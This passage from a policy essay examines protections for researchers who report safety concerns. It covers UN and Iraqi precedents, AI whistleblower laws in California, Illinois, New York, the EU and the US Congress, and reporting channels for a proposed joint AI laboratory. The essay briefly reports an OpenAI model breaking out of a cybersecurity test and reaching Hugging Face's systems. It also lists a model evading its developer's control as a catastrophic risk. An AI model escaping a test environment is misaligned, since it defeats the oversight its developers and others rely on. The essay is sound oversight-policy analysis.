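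Blix suggested in January that the scientists might want proof that they had said nothing their government disliked. Some asked to record the conversation. Witnesses normally want privacy, but these scientists had reason to fear it because officials who had not heard the interview could assume the worst. A researcher from a repressive state who was interviewed by a joint laboratory's investigators might also be safer with a recording to show later, if she had said nothing dangerous.

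American officials claimed that Iraq had threatened to kill scientists who cooperated, along with their families. Whether or not that was true, the scientists knew what had happened to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. He fled to Jordan in 1995 and told UN inspectors about the weapons programmes he had run. He returned to Iraq the next year after the government promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days.

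The United States pressed Blix to take scientists out of the country. He was reluctant to do so against their will, and he doubted that he could protect all their relatives. A scientist might bring his wife and children, but probably not his parents, brothers and cousins. An invitation could also endanger someone who refused it, because the government might wonder why the inspectors had chosen him.

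A government that frightens its scientists makes their testimony hard to believe, even when that testimony would help the government. The American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991, so scientists who told inspectors that no stockpile remained were probably telling the truth. But outsiders had little reason to believe them while the government could punish any other answer.

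### Which threats can an organization stop?

When a government needs an organization's help to carry out a threat, the organization can usually block it by refusing. Lie could have refused to dismiss the American staff, even if refusing had cost the UN money. The UN had no comparable way to make Romania issue Mazilu a travel permit. An organization that cannot stop the harm may still be able to replace lost pay.

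| Threat from a home government | Can the organization prevent it? | Can it compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for disclosing secrets | Partly, by asserting immunity for official words | Legal costs and pay, but not time in prison |
| Loss of security clearance | No, though it can control access to its own files | Partly, with pay or other work |
| Recall from secondment | Often, if she has a staff contract of her own | Yes for lost pay, but not for the post at home |
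| Pressure on relatives | No | Hardly at all |

The laboratory would have its strongest case for immunity if the prosecution were based on what the researcher told internal investigators. Its own rules would have required her to answer, so it could hardly say she had spoken in a private capacity. The case would be much weaker if she had told a journalist without permission, as Emma Reilly's dismissal suggests. Immunity also might not help her if the charge concerned a national secret she had learned in her previous job.

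A government can also say that the alleged crime had nothing to do with official work. In 1979, Polish authorities arrested Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish UN staff member visiting the country on her way to a post in Mongolia. A military court sentenced her to seven years in prison for spying, and she remained in prison until 1984 despite the UN's protests. If a state already holds an official and rejects the Secretary-General's view, a legal presumption in the official's favour gives little protection until the state changes its position.

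Losing a security clearance is a milder punishment than prison, but more staff may fear it. A government can revoke a clearance quietly, and courts are often reluctant to question its judgment. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An international tribunal would have no authority over such a decision at all.

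The damage inside the laboratory would depend on who vetted its staff. The EU institutions and NATO rely on member states to vet people for access to their more sensitive classified information. If the laboratory did the same, the researcher's government could stop her work without recalling her. If the laboratory did its own vetting, she could keep working there but might not be able to return to a classified job at home.

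Recall is easier to resist. If she has a staff contract with the laboratory and refuses her ministry's order to come home, the laboratory can keep employing her until the contract ends. It could also offer her a new one, as the UN could have done for Yakimetz. She would still lose the post her government was keeping for her. If the ministry had lent her to the laboratory and paid her throughout, she would have no contract with the laboratory, which would have to decide quickly whether to hire her.

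Pressure on relatives is the hardest threat to deal with. The organization may never learn of it, because reporting the pressure could make it worse, and a staff member who withdraws a complaint may not be free to explain why. The organization could help her partner and children move, and some proposals for AI agreements include asylum for people who report violations. But her parents might not want to leave, and she might keep quiet so that they don't have to choose between moving and facing retaliation.

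## What protects AI company researchers who report safety concerns today?

A researcher at a private AI company can sue her employer in an ordinary court, but a UN official generally cannot. Until recently, the researcher had few grounds to sue if she was punished for raising safety concerns, because most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, and few laws dealt with the dangers of AI. California began to change this in 2025, and a similar law takes effect in Illinois in January 2027. Congress had passed no federal equivalent by the start of December 2026, so her protection depends on where she works and, in California, on her job.

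### Exit agreements and company promises

In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

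That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

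OpenAI released former staff from most of the non-disparagement clauses and later published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of that policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

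Companies can rewrite such policies, and most American employers can dismiss staff at any time for almost any lawful reason, including refusing to answer internal investigators. The *Garrity* rule, which keeps a public employee's compelled answers out of a criminal trial, generally does not protect private companies' employees. Researchers therefore need statutory protection in addition to a company's promise.

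### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026.

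Every employee of a frontier developer may report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. Only a "covered employee" may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI points out that this could include anyone working on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide which.

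A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
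- evade the control of its developer or user

If the researcher with the missing result worked for such a company, she would have a good case. Her job is to test for dangerous capabilities, and a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen is close to the first item on the list. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, but she would not have to accuse her manager of anything. SB 53 therefore protects scientific dissent that the UN's policy leaves out. The company could still argue that the test was faulty, or that the model only repeated publicly available information, which the definition excludes.

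The threshold is a more serious weakness. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues doubt that existing law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Under SB 53, she would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, unless she could identify a violation.

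The researcher might be able to identify one. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. If her company had promised to weigh such test results before continuing a training run, omitting one could violate the framework. Any employee could report that, including the engineer who ran the test.

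### Where the report goes and what happens next

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduces the main whistleblower section of SB 53. A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Telling a journalist doesn't count, but telling her own manager does, so an objection in a meeting could be protected.

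LawAI doubts that the outside recipients could do much. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. AI researchers may therefore keep quiet because they doubt that anyone would act, the reason UN staff gave most often for not reporting.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in a report. UN staff have no comparable right.

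A covered employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she anonymously reported an honest but poorly supported worry and a colleague guessed her name, she could face retaliation and have no claim under this section.

A researcher who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The UN bulletin offers a second defence, that the action was not meant to punish or injure the person who reported. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a manager's sincere belief that the researcher was disruptive would not be enough.

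A California judge can also block a dismissal while the case continues. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangers. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit and a court order are much more likely to deter it.

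### Illinois and New York

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (*Public Act 0538*) on 6 July 2026. Its whistleblower section copies much of California's SB 53, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of bodies that can receive reports. It leaves out SB 53's rules on the burden of proof, court orders and legal fees.

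The Illinois act also creates no private right to sue, and its fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, do not cover retaliation. An employee who lost her job would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which allows lawsuits. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the new law amends the Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of AI violations. Since 2025, the Whistleblower Act has also protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

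The AI act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review reports that many of the developers' duties, including publishing frameworks and undergoing yearly outside audits, begin only in 2028, so staff will have fewer violations to report in the first year.

New York's general whistleblower law protects AI researchers better than SB 53 in some ways. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without a 50-casualty threshold. Employees must normally try to inform their employer before telling a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence.

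New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. A company that hid an incident would then be breaking the law, and staff could report it as a violation. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, has also invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential online portal, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The firm advises AI companies to expect more complaints and to train managers not to retaliate. Staff who use the portal still rely on general law for protection against dismissal.

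### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would fill many of these gaps. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever the size of the company or its models.

They could report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The last category is broader than SB 53 because it has no casualty threshold. But the researcher would have to reasonably believe that her company had failed to respond properly, while under SB 53 the danger itself is enough.

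The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and to supervisors or others in the company with authority to investigate. It would also protect testimony in government and congressional investigations. A witness who told the company's investigators about an AI danger would be reporting to people with that authority, so the bill should cover her even if she had not volunteered.

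It would also forbid employers to blacklist people or harm them after they leave. That would help a researcher whose former manager warned other laboratories against her, though none of them would have to hire her. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill, and that Grassley argues companies' severance and confidentiality agreements still deter people from coming forward.

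Under the bill, a worker would complain first to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal jury. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay, plus damages and legal costs. The first complaint would follow the procedure of an aviation safety law, which allows only 90 days to file. A researcher who spent four months looking for a new job before complaining might be too late. The six-year limit for claims described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the lawsuit.

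In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. He and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In July, the Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill by a vote of 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* attributes the deadlock to disagreements over Iran and military spending, not AI.

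Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, which need not hurt a proposal whose first sponsors came equally from both parties.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a measure to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. A House bill under revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. If Congress overrode SB 53 completely without passing Grassley's bill, researchers in California would have less protection than they do now.

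### Europe

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied Directive 2019/1937 to people who report infringements of the Act. The Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former workers, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer at work because of a report. SB 53 does not protect relatives and colleagues, and LawAI considers this a real deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

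The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language. The office can send questions back without learning who they are, which removes one of the main drawbacks of anonymous reports.

A researcher in Europe would still have to connect her concern to a breach of EU law. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so a dangerous result from a model still in training might not be a breach yet. A researcher in San Francisco could also use the tool, but she would probably struggle to enforce the Directive against an American employer that dismissed her there.

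British law is simpler on this point, which matters because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. It protects workers who reasonably believe they are disclosing, in the public interest, a danger to anyone's health or safety or the deliberate concealment of such a danger. The missing result could fit either description. An employment tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy |
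|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees for violations; only "covered employees" for catastrophic risks | Violations of law; dangers from catastrophic risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues with authority to investigate | Lawsuit, court order blocking the dismissal, legal fees |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | "Covered employees"; others under the general act | Much the same as in California | As in California, plus the emergency management agency | Lawsuit under the general Whistleblower Act |
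| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Lawsuit for reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
| EU, AI Act and Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former workers and connected people | Actual or likely infringements of the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public under certain conditions | National courts, with the burden of proof on the employer |
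| US federal bill, not passed | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses, failures to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### A resignation and two disputed dismissals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Reuters quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports the timeframe he gave as "a decade", which is several years longer. Both reports link his resignation to the pressure on Congress to act.

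Coxon left in protest, and neither report suggests that Anthropic punished him. Whistleblower law would have given him little protection, since his warning concerned the whole industry rather than a particular violation or test. Resigning got him public attention, but someone who resigns loses access to the records that could prove a more specific concern.

A dismissal at OpenAI is harder to assess. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger laws, concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

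SB 53's burden of proof is meant for disputes like this one, and the timing might be enough to make OpenAI justify itself. But harm to children from a consumer product does not clearly meet the definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably have to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after he had sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security. He said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, while OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to it. OpenAI's stated reason was that he had leaked information. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. As with Whelan at the OPCW and Reilly at the UN, the employer based its case on how the employee had shared information. A law that protects disclosures only to certain recipients still lets employers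 base a case on disclosures to anyone else.

### Can staff confide in outside evaluators?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who are there every day could hear about a missing result long before a regulator would. The pledge alone does not settle whether they could keep a source's name from the company.

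SB 53 would not clearly protect that conversation. An outside evaluator is not a public authority and is usually not the researcher's superior or fellow employee. The law would protect her more clearly if she reported the same facts to her manager, even though she may trust her manager less. The federal bill might cover her, because it protects reports to anyone "working for the employer" whom she reasonably believes can investigate, but a company could argue that an independent evaluator does not work for it.

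The evaluators have a similar problem because SB 53, as LawAI points out, gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation. A company that disliked an evaluator's questions could end the arrangement. The federal bill would protect individual evaluators whom the company paid as contractors, but perhaps not those paid by a charity to keep them independent.

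Most of the protection therefore has to come from the agreement between the company and the evaluator. It could state that staff do not breach confidentiality by speaking to evaluators, and that evaluators may withhold the names of staff who do. Without such terms, a researcher who confides in an evaluator has to trust the evaluator to be discreet and the company not to retaliate.

### Why national laws might not reach a joint laboratory

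If the joint laboratory were an ordinary company owned by several governments, the employment law of the place where it operated would normally apply. If it were an international organization with the usual immunities, its researchers probably could not enforce that law.

Cynthia Brzak, an American employee of the UN refugee agency, accused the head of the agency of touching her sexually at a meeting in 2003, which he denied. She said the UN retaliated after she complained, and she sued in New York under American law. In 2010, a federal appeals court held that the 1946 Convention made the UN immune and upheld the dismissal of her case without deciding whether her account was true.

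Immunity is not always this complete. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that organizations relying on the general US immunity statute have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover some commercial activities. A founding treaty could still grant the laboratory more. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from an employment claim, partly because the workers had a reasonable alternative way to pursue it, including the agency's appeals board. A laboratory in Europe with no credible tribunal might therefore have more trouble keeping its immunity.

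SB 53 might not protect a researcher on loan from a Californian company to the laboratory, even though the company would still employ her. The section on catastrophic risk protects reports about danger from "the frontier developer's activities", which might not cover danger from the laboratory's training run. The company might also have its own reasons for staying on good terms with the laboratory.

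The founding states could waive immunity for retaliation claims, though they might not want the host country's judges to examine the laboratory's secrets. If they didn't, the laboratory's staff rules would have to provide the protection that national law could not. If those rules merely copied the UN's, a researcher who moved there from California would lose her right to report a danger without having to accuse anyone of misconduct.

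## How could researchers in a joint AI laboratory report safely?

The states that founded a joint laboratory could write better protection into its treaty than the UN's rules or most national laws offer. Several proposals for international AI agreements already include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, but these are meant mainly to catch governments that secretly break the agreement. The researcher with the missing result would instead be reporting her own managers, in a laboratory that her government partly owns.

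### Proposals for catching governments that cheat

The idea that scientists could help police a treaty predates modern AI. In the early 1990s, the physicist Joseph Rotblat argued that a ban on nuclear weapons should give citizens a legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how AI staff could report a government determined to hide a violation. Such a government might film its scientists at work or tamper with their computers, so encrypted email would not be safe. Staff would instead regularly visit a building secured by the inspecting side, perhaps near their offices. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a guard timing them could not tell who had something to report.

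During a visit, an employee could read what her government had declared about her work and say whether it was true. She would use a computer whose screen neither side's supervisors could see. She could describe a violation and suggest where to look, but she could not hand over models, data or code. If the government sent impostors in place of the real staff, the impostors could report that too.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) want interviews held on neutral ground with guarantees of privacy and safety, and asylum offered to people who report violations. They estimate that states could set up both interviews and whistleblower programmes in under a year, because neither needs new technology.

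Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put similar promises into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the most dangerous AI research. Article X of their draft protects anyone who gives credible information in good faith about a violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It covers contractors, officials and suppliers, as well as relatives and close associates. Governments could not dismiss, blacklist, prosecute or imprison these people, or cancel their visas, and no confidentiality agreement could stop a protected report.

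The draft also promises asylum and safe travel for them and their families. A 1992 American law provides some precedent, as it offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in advanced weapons. Existing nuclear agreements are weaker. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor International Atomic Energy Agency inspections protect an informant whose government retaliates.

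Two clauses of Article X conflict. One allows the body that receives reports to disclose an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, while the other requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American who reported a secret American project would need to know which clause prevails.

The draft's interview clause is also risky for staff, because it lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) repeats the suggestion. A witness is unlikely to accuse her government in front of one of its officials, though if she is frightened she may want one there to confirm that she revealed nothing, as some Iraqi scientists apparently did in 2003.

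Scher also suggests paying for information. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone else could confirm the report, to discourage false allegations. Scher and colleagues warn that rewards may look like paying citizens to defect.

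### What changes inside a shared laboratory

The draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a limit several models had already exceeded by 2025. A joint laboratory working at the frontier would therefore violate the agreement. The laboratory's founders could still borrow the agreement's protections, but they would have to adapt them.

Dropping a test result may not break any rule, unlike a government hiding a data centre, which clearly breaks the agreement. Under Article X, a researcher would be protected only if she could show a violation or a serious risk of extinction, so she would have no protection for arguing that her manager had misread a test.

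Rewards and asylum would also help her less. Someone who exposes a secret government programme may expect to lose her country and her career, but the researcher hopes to keep both. A missing test result would not lead to a fine, so there would be no money to share with her. A reward would also let her manager argue that she had a personal interest, the objection that defeated Francesco Zambon's claim at ILOAT. Compensation for any losses she suffers for reporting would be safer than a reward.

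The shared laboratory's one large advantage is that its members can agree in advance to open its records to an independent office. The researcher would then only have to tell that office where to look, while an informant in a hostile state may have to prove the whole case herself.

### How many people have to stay silent?

Baker and colleagues rely on large groups being hard to keep quiet. They count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's first Gemini models, though the companies define contributors differently.

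If n people know of a breach and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 50 people, the chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent, if each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, and about 92 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance. Even a manager who trusted each of his staff almost completely would therefore face a large risk of being reported, which might deter him from a breach.

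The missing result is a harder case because only four people saw it. If each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them will is 8 per cent. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it is 19 per cent. Each of the four would need a 22 per cent chance of reporting to match the 64 per cent that a group of 50 reaches at 2 per cent each.

Both percentages are only illustrations. UN staff who answered the Joint Inspection Unit's survey had reported misconduct at far higher rates, but most of what they reported was presumably less dangerous to report than a secret that several governments wanted to keep.

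Assuming that staff decide independently whether to report overstates the chance that anyone will. Staff in one laboratory may answer to the same manager, depend on the same host state for their visas, and have seen what happened to the last person who complained. If they all fear the same reprisal, they will tend to stay silent together. The table shows how much this lowers the chance of at least one report from 50 people when their average willingness to report stays the same.

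| How fear affects the 50 people | Average of 2% each | Average of 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 64% | 92% |
| In half of cases fear silences everyone; in the rest each reports with probability 4% or 10% | 44% | 50% |
| In four cases out of five fear silences everyone; in the rest each reports with probability 10% or 25% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, neither braver staff nor a thousand more witnesses would raise the figure, because shared fear keeps everyone silent in four cases out of five. The laboratory can raise it only by making that fear less common. Seeing one colleague report a problem and keep her job might reassure the other 49 more than any poster about the hotline.

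A determined violator would also choose who knows about the violation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small, carefully vetted group could defeat a whistleblower programme. They also expect AI to take over some of the work, which would leave fewer human witnesses. With ten people instead of 50, the chance of a report falls to 18 per cent if each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, and to 40 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance. They suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. People could remove that training, but they would then be potential witnesses.

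### A channel that bypasses management

The founding treaty could create a safety authority alongside the laboratory, with its own staff, a budget fixed for several years and the right to see any record. The authority would answer to a council of the member states, not to the head of the laboratory. Researchers could visit its office or write to it through a system that the laboratory's IT department did not run.

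The authority would find out whether the people approving the training run had seen the result, but it would not decide whether the model was safe. If they had not seen the result, the authority would show it to them within a few days and tell her that it had done so. UN staff who make a report have no general right to be told even this.

The authority would cost money and would increase the number of people who know the laboratory's secrets. The head of the laboratory would still make the decision, but he would have to see the evidence first. He would probably complain that a second management was supervising him, though he should welcome the help if his own staff had kept the result from him.

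Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. American aviation offers a closer model for a laboratory's reporting channel. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety incidents to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

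The authority could also make the researcher's report less necessary. Whenever a test finished, the laboratory's computers could send the authority a hash of the results file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which doesn't reveal the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. The authority could then compare its list of hashes with the results in the approval report and notice if a result was missing, without anyone having to report it. It would still miss any test run outside the system.

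### Routine visits for everyone

A researcher who makes an appointment with investigators draws attention to herself. If all forty people with access to the training run visited the authority once a month, her manager could not infer anything from her visit, and a gap in her calendar would not narrow the group of people who might have reported a problem. Visits of fifteen minutes each would take only 120 hours of interviewing a year. The authority could see staff elsewhere in the laboratory less often.

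The interviewer would ask everyone the same questions. People who had run tests would also read the part of the approval report that described their work and say whether anything was missing. The researcher would then have seen the omission before the decision, instead of learning of it by chance weeks later. Scher proposes a similar check for organizations under inspection, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that the organization is complying. He expects this to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

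To have a 90 per cent chance of hearing about the result from at least one of the four people who saw it, an organization needs each of them to speak up with a probability of about 44 per cent. Few organizations could expect that of volunteers. It is more plausible when an interviewer asks each person directly and in private, because they can then keep the secret only by lying.

Fifteen minutes may be too short for a complicated story. The researcher could bring a written note, and if the interviewer needed more time with her, he could lengthen everyone's next visit.

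Some staff would dislike the visits. Americans who worked for the UN in the 1950s had good reason to fear official questions about their loyalty, and a compulsory monthly interview could turn into that kind of questioning. The authority should therefore ask only about tests, records and approvals. Scher lists polygraphs as a possible aid to interviews but concedes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. A laboratory that wanted candid staff would do better without them.

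Member states would worry that an interviewer from a rival country might collect secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on which questions interviewers may ask, so that staff can tell their employer if an interviewer presses them for more. They also suggest hiring interviewers from third countries. In a joint laboratory, these could be citizens of non-member states.

### A duty to answer, and a limit on how others use the answers

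If the authority opened an investigation, the researcher would have to answer its questions truthfully, as she would at the UN. In return, the laboratory and every member state would agree not to use her answers, or any evidence they found by following up on those answers, against her. UN witnesses have no such guarantee. If she admitted that she had waited six weeks before speaking, or that she had kept a copy of the result on her laptop, nobody could use that admission to discipline or prosecute her. She would lose this protection only if she deliberately lied.

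Prosecutors would object that guilty people could escape conviction by confessing. They could cite the case of Oliver North, a former White House aide. In 1990, an American appeals court set aside his convictions because the testimony he gave Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

The treaty could reduce this danger by treating subjects differently from witnesses. A manager under suspicion could refuse to incriminate himself, as he could in an OLAF interview, but he would get no immunity for what he chose to say. The authority would also have to seal a copy of its evidence before each interview, so that prosecutors could show what evidence it already had. Sealing the evidence might slow an urgent inquiry.

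States have already agreed to a milder rule for air accidents. Under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, they keep statements to accident investigators out of other proceedings unless an authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. The laboratory's rule should omit this exception, because a witness cannot predict how the authority will decide.

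### Room to disagree

The researcher should not have to accuse her manager of misconduct to be safe. The laboratory's rules could protect anyone who states a technical disagreement, whether in a meeting, by email or in a formal report, and anyone who refuses to remove or change a result. Protection would have to start when someone refuses, not when they later report it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions is a good starting point but too slow for a training run. A laboratory could immediately attach a researcher's objection to the approval report. An independent reviewer with full access and no stake in the run would then have ten working days to write a short opinion, and a panel could study the question in more depth later.

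The scientists leading the project could fairly complain about delay and about weak arguments gaining official standing. Most dangerous-looking test results probably have an innocent explanation. But if this one does, the reviewer can say so in a page, which would give the manager a written defence. Developers can usually pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, so a pause would mainly waste computing time. The laboratory could limit that waste by pausing only when the reviewer recommended it.

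### An outside judge

If the manager then gave the researcher a poor appraisal or let her contract lapse, she would complain to a panel of judges from outside the laboratory. The panel would decide whether the manager had retaliated, and its decision would bind the laboratory, whereas the UN Ethics Office can only recommend. Once she had shown that she spoke up and then suffered harm, the laboratory would have to justify its treatment of her with clear and convincing evidence. The panel could extend her contract while it considered the case. It should also protect a colleague whom the manager punished by mistake, which the UN's policy does not do.

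The panel would have few cases. In 2025 the UN Ethics Office started about 1.5 preliminary reviews for every thousand people it served. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 staff would have one or two complaints a year. Even if scientists complained five times as often, three part-time judges could handle the cases.

Managers would object that poor performers could use complaints to protect themselves, and some certainly would try. The laboratory's best defence is to write honest appraisals before any dispute begins, so that it can more easily show that a later bad one is genuine. Member states might resent paying awards ordered by judges they do not control, but they would have agreed to the panel when they signed the treaty, and the UN's members had to pay such awards in the 1950s.

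### Going home

The laboratory's judges could not order the researcher's ministry to take her back, so before she arrived, the laboratory would need the ministry's written promise to give her a post at her old grade when she returned. If the ministry failed to do so within three months of her return, a fund the member states had paid into in advance would pay her two years' salary.

Paying everyone who returned without a post would mean that no researcher had to prove retaliation. A ministry can always find another reason for having no vacancy, and a researcher who had reported in confidence would have to reveal that she had done so to make her case.

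The fund need not cost much. Suppose the laboratory had 200 seconded scientists on three-year terms, so that about 67 went home each year. If one in ten found no post, and the average salary was €150,000, the fund would pay about €2 million a year. Some of that would go to people whose ministries had good reasons not to take them back.

Ministries would be reluctant to promise a post to someone they might no longer trust with secrets, but they could let the fund pay her instead. American federal employees who transfer to an international organization already have a general right to return to their old job or a similar one, so there is a precedent for such a promise. Neither the promise nor the money would make a private company hire her. The laboratory could offer her a research post for a further year, so that she could at least look for work while still employed.

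### A promise not to prosecute

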